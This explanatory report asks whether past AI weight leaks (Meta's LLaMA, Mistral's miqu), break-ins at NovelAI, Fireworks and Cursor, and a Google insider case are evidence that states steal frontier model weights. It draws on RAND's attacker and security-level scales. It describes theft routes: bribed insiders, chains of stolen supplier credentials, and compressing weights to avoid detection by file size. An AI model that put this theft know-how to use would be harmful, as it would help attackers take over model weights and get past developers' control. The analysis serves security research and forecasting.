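# AI model weight leaks and forecasts as evidence on state theft

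## What counts as state theft of an AI model, and how a base rate works

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has a file of the weights can run the model and alter it. In several widely read scenarios about the future of AI, a government steals such a file from a leading company within a few years. In the best known, AI 2027, China steals an American company's strongest model in February 2027.

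One way to test the assumption is to ask how often state theft has happened before. As of early December 2026, no government, victim or security firm had publicly confirmed a state theft of a frontier model's weights. (A frontier model is one at least as capable as the best models that exist when it is made.) How much we can conclude from this depends on what counts as state theft, which past events resemble it, and how many thefts would ever become public.

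### Why a state might want the file

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from RAND (2024), a study by an American research organization of how AI companies could protect their weights. RAND focused on weights because they are produced from all of a model's expensive inputs: computing power, data and improvements in method. Estimates at the time put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief also needs the architecture, the layout the weights fit into, but can sometimes infer it from the weights.

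Theft also removes the developer's control over how the model is used. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, explained this in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A company can monitor its customers because the model runs on its own servers, but it can't monitor a thief who runs the model elsewhere. The thief can also retrain the model to answer dangerous requests that the company trained it to refuse.

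The value of stolen weights has limits. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, contrasts weights with the know-how behind them. Stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen training method helps the thief build one model after another. A state with enough chips and engineers might prefer the method.

Banerjee, in the short and admittedly rushed blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubted that a state could make money from a stolen model. The state would lack the chips to undercut the original developer on price, and other governments would have little reason to buy the model if freely available ones trail the best by only a few months. Banerjee saw more value in removing the model's safeguards to use it for surveillance or weapons work, and in stealing an unreleased model, especially one that speeds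 up AI research.

Nevo partly disagreed about how fast a stolen model loses its value. In a race between countries, a stolen model might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. And a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

### Leak, theft and state theft

A leak happens when weights get out through someone who had permission to hold them. In 2023, for example, Meta's LLaMA model spread online after Meta shared it with researchers. Theft happens when someone without permission takes the weights, or when an insider takes them for such a person, as when an engineer copies the file for a rival company. State theft is theft that a government carries out or directs, as when the engineer copies the file on the orders of a foreign intelligence service.

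Incidents can also be classified without separating leaks from theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider whether the transfer was authorized, regardless of the person's access rights, so an insider who is allowed to see the material but passes it to an outsider acts without authorization. This definition suits a security team, which has to stop both leaks and theft, but it works less well for counting espionage because it groups an employee who shares a file out of carelessness or enthusiasm with a recruited spy.

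Government involvement also comes in degrees. When a criminal gang steals weights and sells them to a state, the case is state theft only if the state commissioned it, and outsiders will rarely know whether it did.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the hardest case to classify. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". RAND includes distillation among the 38 routes by which an attacker could steal a model, because its study covered mimicking weights as well as copying them. These campaigns are not state theft of weights, however much capability they transferred, because the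 companies collected the models' answers without obtaining the weight files, and because a government can be aware of a campaign without directing it. A tally that included every route on RAND's list would count them and be much higher.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

RAND sorted all 38 routes into nine categories, including stolen passwords, software flaws, compromised suppliers, bribery and extortion of staff, and physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover. RAND included a route if attackers had already used it somewhere, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. Most of the evidence comes from attacks on other kinds of systems, so the list shows what attackers can do but gives little indication of how often anyone has done it to an AI company.

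RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to describe who could use these routes. Each class applies to an operation, so one government may run some operations at OC4 and a few at OC5. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, and a company at a given level should be able to hold off attackers in the class with the same number.

| Class | Typical attackers | Team | Duration | Budget, up to | What the matching level offers |
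|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most of them |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with access | Several months | $1 million | SL3 likely stops them |
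| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 likely stops most standard operations |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly stop most of them |

The protection is less certain toward the bottom of the table. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

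State theft can also fall outside the bottom two rows, because a government can bribe or blackmail an employee, and RAND places insiders in OC3. Nevo argued that no head of a leading AI company has 50 employees whom they could trust, each with 98 percent confidence, not to steal the weights.

The Financial Times reported in early December 2026 that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on this scale, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people and reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had already called state attackers with novel chains of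 software flaws "out of scope" for its safeguards, and had added that no frontier developer meets that bar. The exact rating is open to dispute, but strong defenses cannot be the main reason why no state theft has come to light. Either states have not made a full effort, or they have failed for some other reason, or they have succeeded without being detected.

### Base rates and reference classes

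A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. To estimate the chance of a burglary next year, a forecaster can start from how often burglars have entered similar houses nearby, then adjust for a broken lock on the back door. The similar houses are the reference class, meaning the past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Like the broken lock, the security ratings above are a reason to adjust a base rate, but they cannot supply one.

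The base rate for stolen weights depends largely on the choice of reference class. The closest match is state theft of a frontier model's weights, a class with no confirmed cases and only a few years of history. So short a record could be empty because such thefts are very rare, or because they are fairly common but slow to start.

A wider class includes every case in which a leading model's weights got out, whether by theft or leak. RAND counted at least one such case by 2024, "and arguably two", so even a class this small requires judgment about which models were at the frontier. These cases involve the right kind of model, but their rate is a poor guide to state theft because it mostly measures how carefully companies share files with partners and testers.

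An even wider set of cases covers state theft of other guarded technology, such as weapon designs. The thieves are states and the cases go back decades, but the stolen object is different. Stolen blueprints are of little use without factories and skilled workers, whereas a stolen model needs only chips to run on.

To turn a count of thefts into a base rate, a forecaster must also estimate how many companies held files worth stealing, and for how long. This estimate excludes models whose developers publish the weights, because nobody needs to steal them.

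### From attempt to attribution

Even with settled definitions, a state theft can be counted only after five steps, and cases are lost at each one. A state must attempt the theft and succeed, the victim must discover it, someone must disclose it, and a government, victim or security firm must publicly attribute it to a state.

Most attempts to steal model weights are hidden from the public. RAND wrote that the strongest cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and cited a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, a figure that became public two years later. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many such operations, from any country, have targeted an AI company's weights. Failed attempts don't add to a count of thefts, but without knowing about them, one cannot distinguish a target that states have tried and failed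 to reach from one they have left alone.

Even when a break-in is public, it is hard to tell from outside whether the intruders stole a model. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) described two intrusions at Fireworks, which supplies AI infrastructure. The intruders accessed customers' billing records, internal data, and datasets "and other AI-related data", a phrase that doesn't specify whether model weights were included. Frontier weights run to terabytes, though, and RAND expected that size to make unauthorized copying easier for defenders to notice than the theft of a short document.

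A theft can go unnoticed for a long time because copying a file leaves the original in place. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers hid a back door in a software company's updates. Some 18,000 organizations installed it, and the attackers picked out more than 200 for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo attributed the operation to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service and estimated that its access went undetected for about 14 months, even though the victims included some of the best-defended networks in the world.

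The next step is deciding whether to disclose the theft. Nevo said that what the SolarWinds attackers took is still not fully known, because governments classify such losses and companies often play them down. The strongest evidence on this step comes from RAND's interviews, in which many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They were describing state hacking in general, not AI companies in particular, and outsiders can't check their claim. But the experts were in a position to know, and their claim fits the SolarWinds pattern.

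Attribution is the last step, and a state thief has good reason to prevent it. Banerjee pointed out that a government would risk exposure if it published a stolen model or sold access to it. A developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious rival product. Exposure would damage the government's diplomatic relations and push every AI company to tighten its security, so the sensible course is to use the model quietly. Public attributions also tend to come late. The three American agencies published their distillation advisory in September 2026, about campaigns that had been under way since at least late 2024.

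The public record therefore gives a minimum for the true number of state thefts, unless someone has wrongly blamed a state for a theft. How far the true number exceeds this minimum is unknown, and secrecy alone is not evidence that the difference is large.

The number of known cases is a minimum, and it is closer to the true total for some kinds of event than for others. A leaked model usually appears on a public website, so people discover and disclose it almost immediately, and the list of known leaks is probably close to complete. Thefts by criminals also tend to become known, because criminals want money. Comparing known leaks with known state thefts therefore means comparing a nearly complete list with one that may be missing most cases.

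The same gap affects how to read the scenarios. A writer whose scenario has a state stealing the file in a given month is describing only the first two steps. News reports, indictments and company notices show only thefts that have passed all five. A year without a confirmed theft therefore counts against the scenario only to the extent that a theft in that year would have become public by now.

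## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the Mistral leak of 2024

The two best-known cases in which a strong model's weights got out are Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and an unreleased model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In each case, someone who had permission to hold the weights leaked them, and the files spread across public websites within days. No public evidence connects a government to either leak. The leaks could still be informative about state theft, because a state could get a file through the same kind of person. How informative they are depends on how many people held the files and how hard the companies tried to keep them private.

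### How LLaMA got out

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta had made the models small for their ability so that researchers without large computing clusters could study them. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company was "publicly releasing" the model, but it would consider applications one by one from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories around the world. Most of the public could not get access, and the license barred commercial use.

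The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's researchers in Paris had wanted to publish LLaMA for anyone to download and alter, while its legal and policy staff worried that people would misuse it and that Meta would take the blame. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, decided in late January to move quickly. Meta sent LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests for it. The objections in the newspaper's account were about abuse, bad publicity and regulators, and none concerned foreign intelligence services.

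On March 3, a week after Meta began taking applications, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of all the files. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so the owner has no central copy to take down. AI researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the ones Meta had distributed and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

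The fullest first-hand account comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who published the transcript of an interview with The Verge under the name shawwn (2023). Presser started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the pieces that had already arrived. One contained a working download link to Meta's servers, which Meta had sent to an approved applicant, who apparently left it in the torrent by accident. Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. By then Presser had the files, and copying them to a cloud storage service that charges nothing for downloads took only another 90 minutes. In *llama-dl*, a script that fetched the files from this copy, shawwn reported downloading all four models (235 gigabytes) in 98 minutes.

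Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of links sent out. This was a reasonable guess about Meta's records, because Meta had described sending download links to screened applicants for an earlier model. Meta's statement to reporters did not name anyone.

Many early users of the leaked model said on Twitter that its writing was terrible. Presser traced the problem to Meta's sample code, which made the model choose its next word too randomly and did nothing to stop it from repeating itself. After Presser changed a few settings, the output looked close to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A thief who takes only the weights may lack some of the knowledge needed to use them well, but here one experienced outsider supplied it within days of the leak. About a week after the leak, the programmer Simon Willison, in *Large language models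 are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described LLaMA as part of the first combination that was easy to run on personal hardware, useful, and open enough to tinker with.

### How Meta and the Senate responded

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and said the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Vice described it as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open approach to research.

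Meta tried to slow the spread with copyright law. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent on March 20, asked GitHub, a code-sharing website, to remove Presser's script. GitHub removed the script and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in all. But the notice came 17 days after the torrent and could not remove files that people had already saved. Meta complained of copyright infringement, as a film studio might about a pirated film, which makes the notice odd to read as a response to the loss of a secret.

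In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all" because the public still couldn't easily get the model, while any malicious person who went looking for it could. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a race to the bottom in which companies go from tightly controlling their models to spreading them as widely as possible.

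On June 6, 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office, includes the full letter. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that, with such minimal protections, Meta should have known the model would spread. They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used to keep the files from spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead of giving them the weights.

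Their skepticism about the word "leak" is worth taking seriously. Whoever posted the torrent broke Meta's terms, so LLaMA was a leak in the sense used here. But Meta had sent the file to thousands of people with little to stop them from sharing it, and a company that does this has in effect accepted that the file may get out. The senators said that LLaMA was now available to anyone in the world, and they listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment as harms, but they did not mention that a foreign government might want it.

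Meta's later releases were more open. Llama 2 followed in 2023, and on July 23, 2024, Meta published the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which ranked second among the 67 models tracked at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. Meta called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model" (quoted in Willison 2024, *Introducing Llama 3.1*). In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that Llama 3 had been meant to make open models competitive with closed ones and that Llama 4 was meant to lead (reproduced in Willison 2025).

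The 2023 leak probably did not cause this change. In a discussion titled *Report* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a commenter later claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak. But Meta's researchers had wanted to publish the original LLaMA even before it leaked, and Zuckerberg had already sided with them.

The change in policy also makes later leaks from Meta harder to count. Just before the release of Llama 3.1 405B, a file of almost 820 gigabytes appeared on Hugging Face and then on 4chan, according to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*. The model was near the frontier, and the file was far larger than anything in the LLaMA torrent. But Meta was about to release the same file publicly, so the leak did the company very little harm and gave any government that downloaded the file a head start of perhaps a day. Including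 it in a tally of leaked frontier models would make the tally less useful.

### The earlier model that did not leak

Nine months before LLaMA, Meta had shared OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in almost the same way. Only researchers whom Meta had approved could get the model, and its license barred commercial use. By late July 2022, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 institutions and other recipients in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories (Meta, 2022). Staff checked each request by hand before Meta sent a download link. They gave priority to applicants who had published research, wrote from an institutional email address and explained in detail what they wanted the model for.

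On May 5, 2022, Metaculus, a website that collects and scores its users' predictions, opened two questions about the model OPT-175B. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether the weights would become public through a leak or hack before 2023. Metaculus' *Will Facebook decide to make the weights of the 175B parameter model* (2022) asked whether Facebook would choose to publish them. "The 175B parameter model" could also mean OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights too, but the first question's web address names OPT-175B and the second question names Facebook.

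The median forecast on the leak question, which had 57 forecasters, was 1%. The average was 3.4%, so at least a few of them thought a leak was much more likely than 1%. The question resolved No at the start of 2023. The companion question, with 68 forecasters, also stood at 1% and resolved No.

This result is weak evidence about whether 1% was a good estimate, because No would have been the more likely outcome even if the true chance had been 30%. Two months after the question closed, Meta's next model, LLaMA, leaked within a week of its release. OPT-175B's clean record would have been a poor guide to LLaMA, even though the company, the type of license and the method of access were the same.

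| | OPT-175B | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2022 | February 2023 |
| Number of weights | 175 billion | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion |
| Requests for access | More than 4,500 by late July 2022 | More than 100,000 |
| Access granted to | 668 institutions and other recipients by late July 2022 | 4,000 researchers |
| Leak | None known before 2023 | After one week |

Several differences could explain the contrast. Far more people wanted LLaMA, partly because ChatGPT had come out in between and made language models famous. LLaMA was also much easier to run. Presser noted that its largest version ran on a single powerful chip, while models of similar ability usually needed eight. A leaker who wants an audience has more reason to post a model that people can run.

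The number of holders may matter most. If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *p* of passing a file on, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a thousand. The chance of a leak is then about 49% with 668 holders and about 98% with 4,000. On these numbers, OPT-175B could easily not have leaked and LLaMA was almost certain to leak, even though the individual recipients were equally trustworthy. The real figures surely differed, since an institution may have several people with access, and people likely to leak are not spread evenly among applicants. But the number of holders could explain why one model leaked and the other did not, without assuming that Meta became more careless or that forecasters in 2022 were foolish.

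OPT-175B may also have leaked eventually. A Hugging Face user posted a converted copy of the full model, *OPT 175B NumPy*, on a page that gives neither a date nor the origin of the files. The user may have had permission to share them. If not, the model leaked without the attention that LLaMA received, and the list of known leaks is less complete than it looks, at least for models that few people want to run.

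### How Mistral's model got out

On January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to them the same day. The short description on the model's page, *miqu 70b*, called the model the "first model in the potential series" and did not indicate who had trained it.

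It did, however, give the prompt format as Mistral's. A prompt format is the set of markers that a model expects around a user's message, and it is a clue to the model's origin because developers choose their own. Users also guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized", where "quantized" means compressed. Another clue was that miqu came just behind Mistral Medium, Mistral's strongest model, which the company had not published, on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model handles conversation, according to Second State (2024), a software company that followed the discussion.

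Miqu did even better on some other tests. It scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, behind only GPT-4, according to TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024). The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the best model whose weights Mistral had published, on most early community tests. Enthusiasts ran these tests in a few days on their own computers, so the exact rankings deserve little weight, but the model did resemble Mistral's.

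For three days, nobody outside Mistral knew whether the model had leaked. The company had a habit of publishing models without announcement, once by simply posting a torrent, and some users suspected that it had released miqu itself as a stunt. On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had retrained Llama 2, Meta's published model, as soon as its full computing cluster was available. The main training run had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, in September 2023, about four months before the leak.

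The leaked Mistral model was built on a Meta model that anyone could download, so Mistral lost only the improvements it had made to Meta's work. According to Mensch, the company had since made progress beyond them.

Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not ask the site to take the files down. A Hugging Face user reported the model, arguing that leaving it up would set a dangerous precedent. Others replied that they would upload it again if the site removed it. The files were still there about a year later.

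### Compression and watermarking

Mensch described the leaked copy as compressed and watermarked, features that affect how easily a thief could take a model and avoid being caught.

Developers often store each model weight in 16 bits. Compression rounds the weights so that they take up fewer bits, much as one might write 3.14 instead of 3.14159. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, but the file shrinks and the model can run on cheaper machines. The leaked model had about 69 billion weights, which would fill about 138 gigabytes at 16 bits each. miqudev posted three compressed versions in *miqu-1-70b*, at 48.8, 41.4 and 25.5 gigabytes, or about 5.7, 4.8 and 3 bits per weight. The EQ-Bench result came from the middle version, so a file less than a third of the full size could still rival the strongest models on at least one test.

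Other users then converted the largest version back into the 16-bit format, producing *miqu-1-70b-sf*. This model is easier to modify, but the conversion cannot recover the detail lost when Mistral rounded the weights. Someone used it to build a larger model, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, by stacking overlapping sections of miqu. The larger model's page credits Mistral for the "original (unreleased) model" and urges readers to use the company's official models.

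Compression weakens one of the defenses RAND was counting on, the size of frontier weight files. At the speed Presser's script achieved, miqu's largest file would take about 20 minutes to download. A 2-terabyte file would take about 14 hours, or about five if the thief first compressed it as heavily as miqu's largest version. A copy of that size is still conspicuous, but a thief who can run programs on the company's machines can compress the file before moving it, and a compressed copy is good enough for many purposes.

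A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the owner recognize a copy. Mistral could have made tiny changes to the weights, different for each customer, or trained in a secret passphrase like the one Banerjee described. Mensch did not say which method the company used, or whether the watermark led it to the customer's employee who leaked the model. A watermark would explain how Mistral could identify the source within three days. LLaMA's torrent accidentally included something similar, the download link.

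Neither mark prevented the leak. A watermark can deter only people who know about it and fear the consequences, and it can identify a leaker only after the owner obtains a copy or can query a product that runs on one. Mistral could examine miqu because it was on a public website.

### RAND's count of leaked models

RAND's study says in its introduction that one top model, or arguably two, had leaked, and calls the loss irreversible. A footnote cites a VentureBeat article on Mistral and a Verge article on LLaMA, but does not indicate which leak was the arguable one.

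Of the two leaked models, LLaMA has the stronger claim to have been one of the most capable of its time. In early March 2023, its benchmark results matched or beat those of much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights. CyberScoop described it as the most powerful model available to the public. But it was near the top only briefly, because OpenAI released GPT-4 later that month. Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, appeared when GPT-4 had been out for ten months and was still the best model by most measures. Miqu came close to GPT-4 on one test, but Miqu's own developer called it old, and it was one of the most capable models of its time only on a generous reading.

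A frontier model must at least equal the best, which is a stricter standard than being one of the most capable models. Miqu does not meet it. Whether LLaMA does depends on whether the comparison includes models that companies had trained but not yet announced, such as GPT-4, which must already have existed when LLaMA leaked.

RAND's claim that the leaks were irreversible is well supported. Meta had legal grounds to stop the copying but could not, and Mistral did not try. RAND used the claim to show that strong models can leak and that companies cannot then recover them. The claim does not suggest that anyone stole these two models, so citing the count of leaks as evidence of theft is a misreading.

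### Whether the leaks are evidence about state theft

The argument for counting the leaks as evidence on state theft is that files tend to leak when many people hold them, and a state can exploit this as well as an enthusiast can. An intelligence service could have bribed or tricked any of LLaMA's 4,000 recipients, or had one of its own people apply for access while posing as an academic. It might not have needed the pretense, because Meta was willing to consider applicants from government. Meta had also approved recipients of OPT-175B in 49 countries. A state had so many ways to get these models that hacking would have been unnecessary.

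Both leaks became known because the leakers published the files. Meta cut off the leaked link after Presser had advertised it, and Mensch traced miqu after thousands of people had started discussing it. If the employee of Mistral's customer had quietly handed the model to a government, probably nobody would have read the watermark, and the public would know of no leak, as is now the case for every other model. The two public leaks are therefore just as consistent with several quiet transfers as with none.

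The leaks are good evidence that a state could have obtained LLaMA or miqu, but much weaker evidence that a state would obtain a model its developer is trying hard to protect. Meta sent LLaMA to thousands of strangers and complained about copyright when it spread. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly" and joked with the person who posted it. Neither company treated the weights as something to keep from a foreign government, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a company would do if it tried. Vice reported that at the time of the LLaMA leak, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept the weights of their newest models to themselves and let customers use the models only through an app or a programming interface. The model stolen in AI 2027 is of this kind.

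Leakers and spies also have different motives. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu seem to have wanted others to use the models, and they chose models that were popular and easy to run. A spy wants the model most valuable to the state, which is usually the one the company guards most closely. A state had easier options than stealing the leaked models, since it could wait for the torrent or wait a few months for Meta to publish something better. By the summer of 2024 Meta was giving away one of the strongest models in the world.

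The leaks therefore shouldn't be counted as state thefts or used as a substitute for the missing cases. Two leaks in eleven months is a high yearly rate of leaks, but it doesn't show how often states steal weights.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of holders when a model is closely guarded. If each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, an illustrative assumption, a company that lets 50 people copy them faces about a 5% chance of a leak, and one that lets 500 people copy them faces about a 39% chance. Employees have more to lose than the recipients of LLaMA did, which should lower the chance per person, but a state can offer them money or threaten them, which should raise it. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. A company can at least lower its risk by limiting how many people can copy the file, and an outsider estimating the risk should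 ask for that number before asking how many models have leaked.

Cases where outsiders broke into AI companies, or employees took material without permission, are closer to the kind of theft the scenarios describe.

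## Break-ins and insider cases at AI companies, 2022 to 2026

From 2022 to 2026, outsiders broke into at least half a dozen companies that build or run AI models, and a Google engineer copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI hardware. As far as the public knows, intruders reached weights at only two of these companies, NovelAI and Fireworks AI, and neither makes frontier language models. Nobody has publicly shown that a government carried out or directed any of the cases.

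### The theft at NovelAI

On October 6, 2022, an intruder got into the private code repositories of NovelAI, which sells subscriptions to models that write stories and draw pictures. The company announced the breach within about a day, describing the stolen material as proprietary software and source code without mentioning weights. But the files that spread online over the following days included the weights of its new image model.

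*NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an unofficial user guide, identifies the leaked model as V1, NovelAI's first image model. The company has since published the V1 weights itself, under a license that bars commercial use. NovelAI says it built V1 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model that anyone could already download. As with Mistral's leaked model, the thief therefore gained only what the company had added. By November 2023, NovelAI had replaced V1 with a model with a newer design.

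The NovelAI break-in is still the clearest public case of an outsider stealing a complete set of weights from an AI company. It shows that weights stored alongside ordinary code are no safer than the code. It is weak evidence about companies like OpenAI or Google, which have more money for security and much larger files.

### What the intruders reached at Fireworks

Fireworks runs and customizes openly available models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig's account of the company's October 2026 breaches did not specify whether the "AI-related data" included weights. Other accounts confirm that intruders accessed some customers' weights, although Fireworks called the weights incomplete.

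On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It began warning customers the next day, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). It published a notice on October 9, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). In the notice, Fireworks disclosed that the intruder had reached passwords and access keys that customers had stored with the company. At that point, it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

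A month later, on November 9, Fireworks AI added datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts to the data it listed as affected, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's comparison of the company's two notices. By then Fireworks had hired investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The update also disclosed another intrusion, on October 24, in which an attacker used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines. That intrusion exposed tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person quoted anonymously in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

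"Incomplete" could mean that the intruder copied only part of a file, which would usually be useless without the rest. It could also mean that the customer was still training the model and the file was a saved snapshot, which works but is weaker than the finished version. The two Chinese-language reports differ on this. 林 used a word for "partial", and 杨 used one for "unfinished". 杨 also reported that Fireworks afterward moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra protection, which fits the snapshot reading without proving it. A third possibility is that the file was a small add-on, which companies often train to customize a published model and which works only together with the original. Fireworks has not publicly named the customers or the models.

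It is also unclear whether the intruders kept copies. Fireworks confirmed that they accessed the weights, but not that they took them. In a count of thefts, the incident is best treated as a probable theft of weights of unknown value. It was almost certainly not the theft of a frontier model, because the customers who train on Fireworks mostly start from models that are already public.

The October 6 breach appears to have been ordinary crime. Fireworks linked it to a financially motivated group that practices "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to a company's AI services and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Greig reported that researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant had seen such fraud cost a single organization more than $100,000 in a day. A group like this looks for access keys and may have come across the weights in the process. According to Claims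 Journal, Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the October 24 intrusion, so the public has less reason to rule out a state in that case.

The incident also affected customers. Uber reported that someone had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' license data without setting off its alerts. Notion, which makes workplace software, found that the exposed data included customers' conversations with its AI.

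The worst case involved Cursor, a coding tool. An attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks to open a store of coding records, and found further credentials inside. *Cursor victime d’une cyberattaque* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that the attacker went on to reach several internal tools and source code repositories. On October 29 the attacker planted a malicious copy of an Anthropic coding extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the extension exposed as many as 5,000 developers to an attempt to install a back door on their computers.

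David cautioned that no company has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three incidents. Even so, the Cursor case shows why a supplier is a promising target for someone who wants weights. The attacker started with one supplier's key and ended with a chance to enter thousands of programmers' machines. If even a few of those programmers worked at a leading AI company, the same route would have led toward its internal systems. As Uber's silent alerts show, an intruder who logs in with valid credentials looks like a legitimate user, and a company may not notice until someone else tells it.

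### The Google engineer

According to prosecutors, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for about a year starting in May 2022. Ding pasted material into a notes program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They did not include the weights of any model.

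Ding took what RAND's follow-up study calls know-how, which a state may value more than any single model. Two thousand pages of text fit in an email attachment, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, so how easily Ding copied the files is a poor guide to how easily an employee could remove weights.

Google was slow to detect Ding's copying. While copying files, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make Ding appear to be at work while in China. Google discovered the earlier uploads at the end of December 2023, after learning that Ding had appeared before investors in Beijing as a chief executive. Prosecutors made the case public in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage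 and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The Ding case comes closest to state theft of all the cases here. Economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors argued that Ding meant to help two such bodies in China, and showed the jury his application to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai. They did not need to prove that a government asked for the theft. On the public evidence, Ding was an entrepreneur who stole first and looked for state support afterward. The case is therefore theft for a state's benefit, and a tally of state thefts should leave it out unless evidence appears that Chinese officials directed it.

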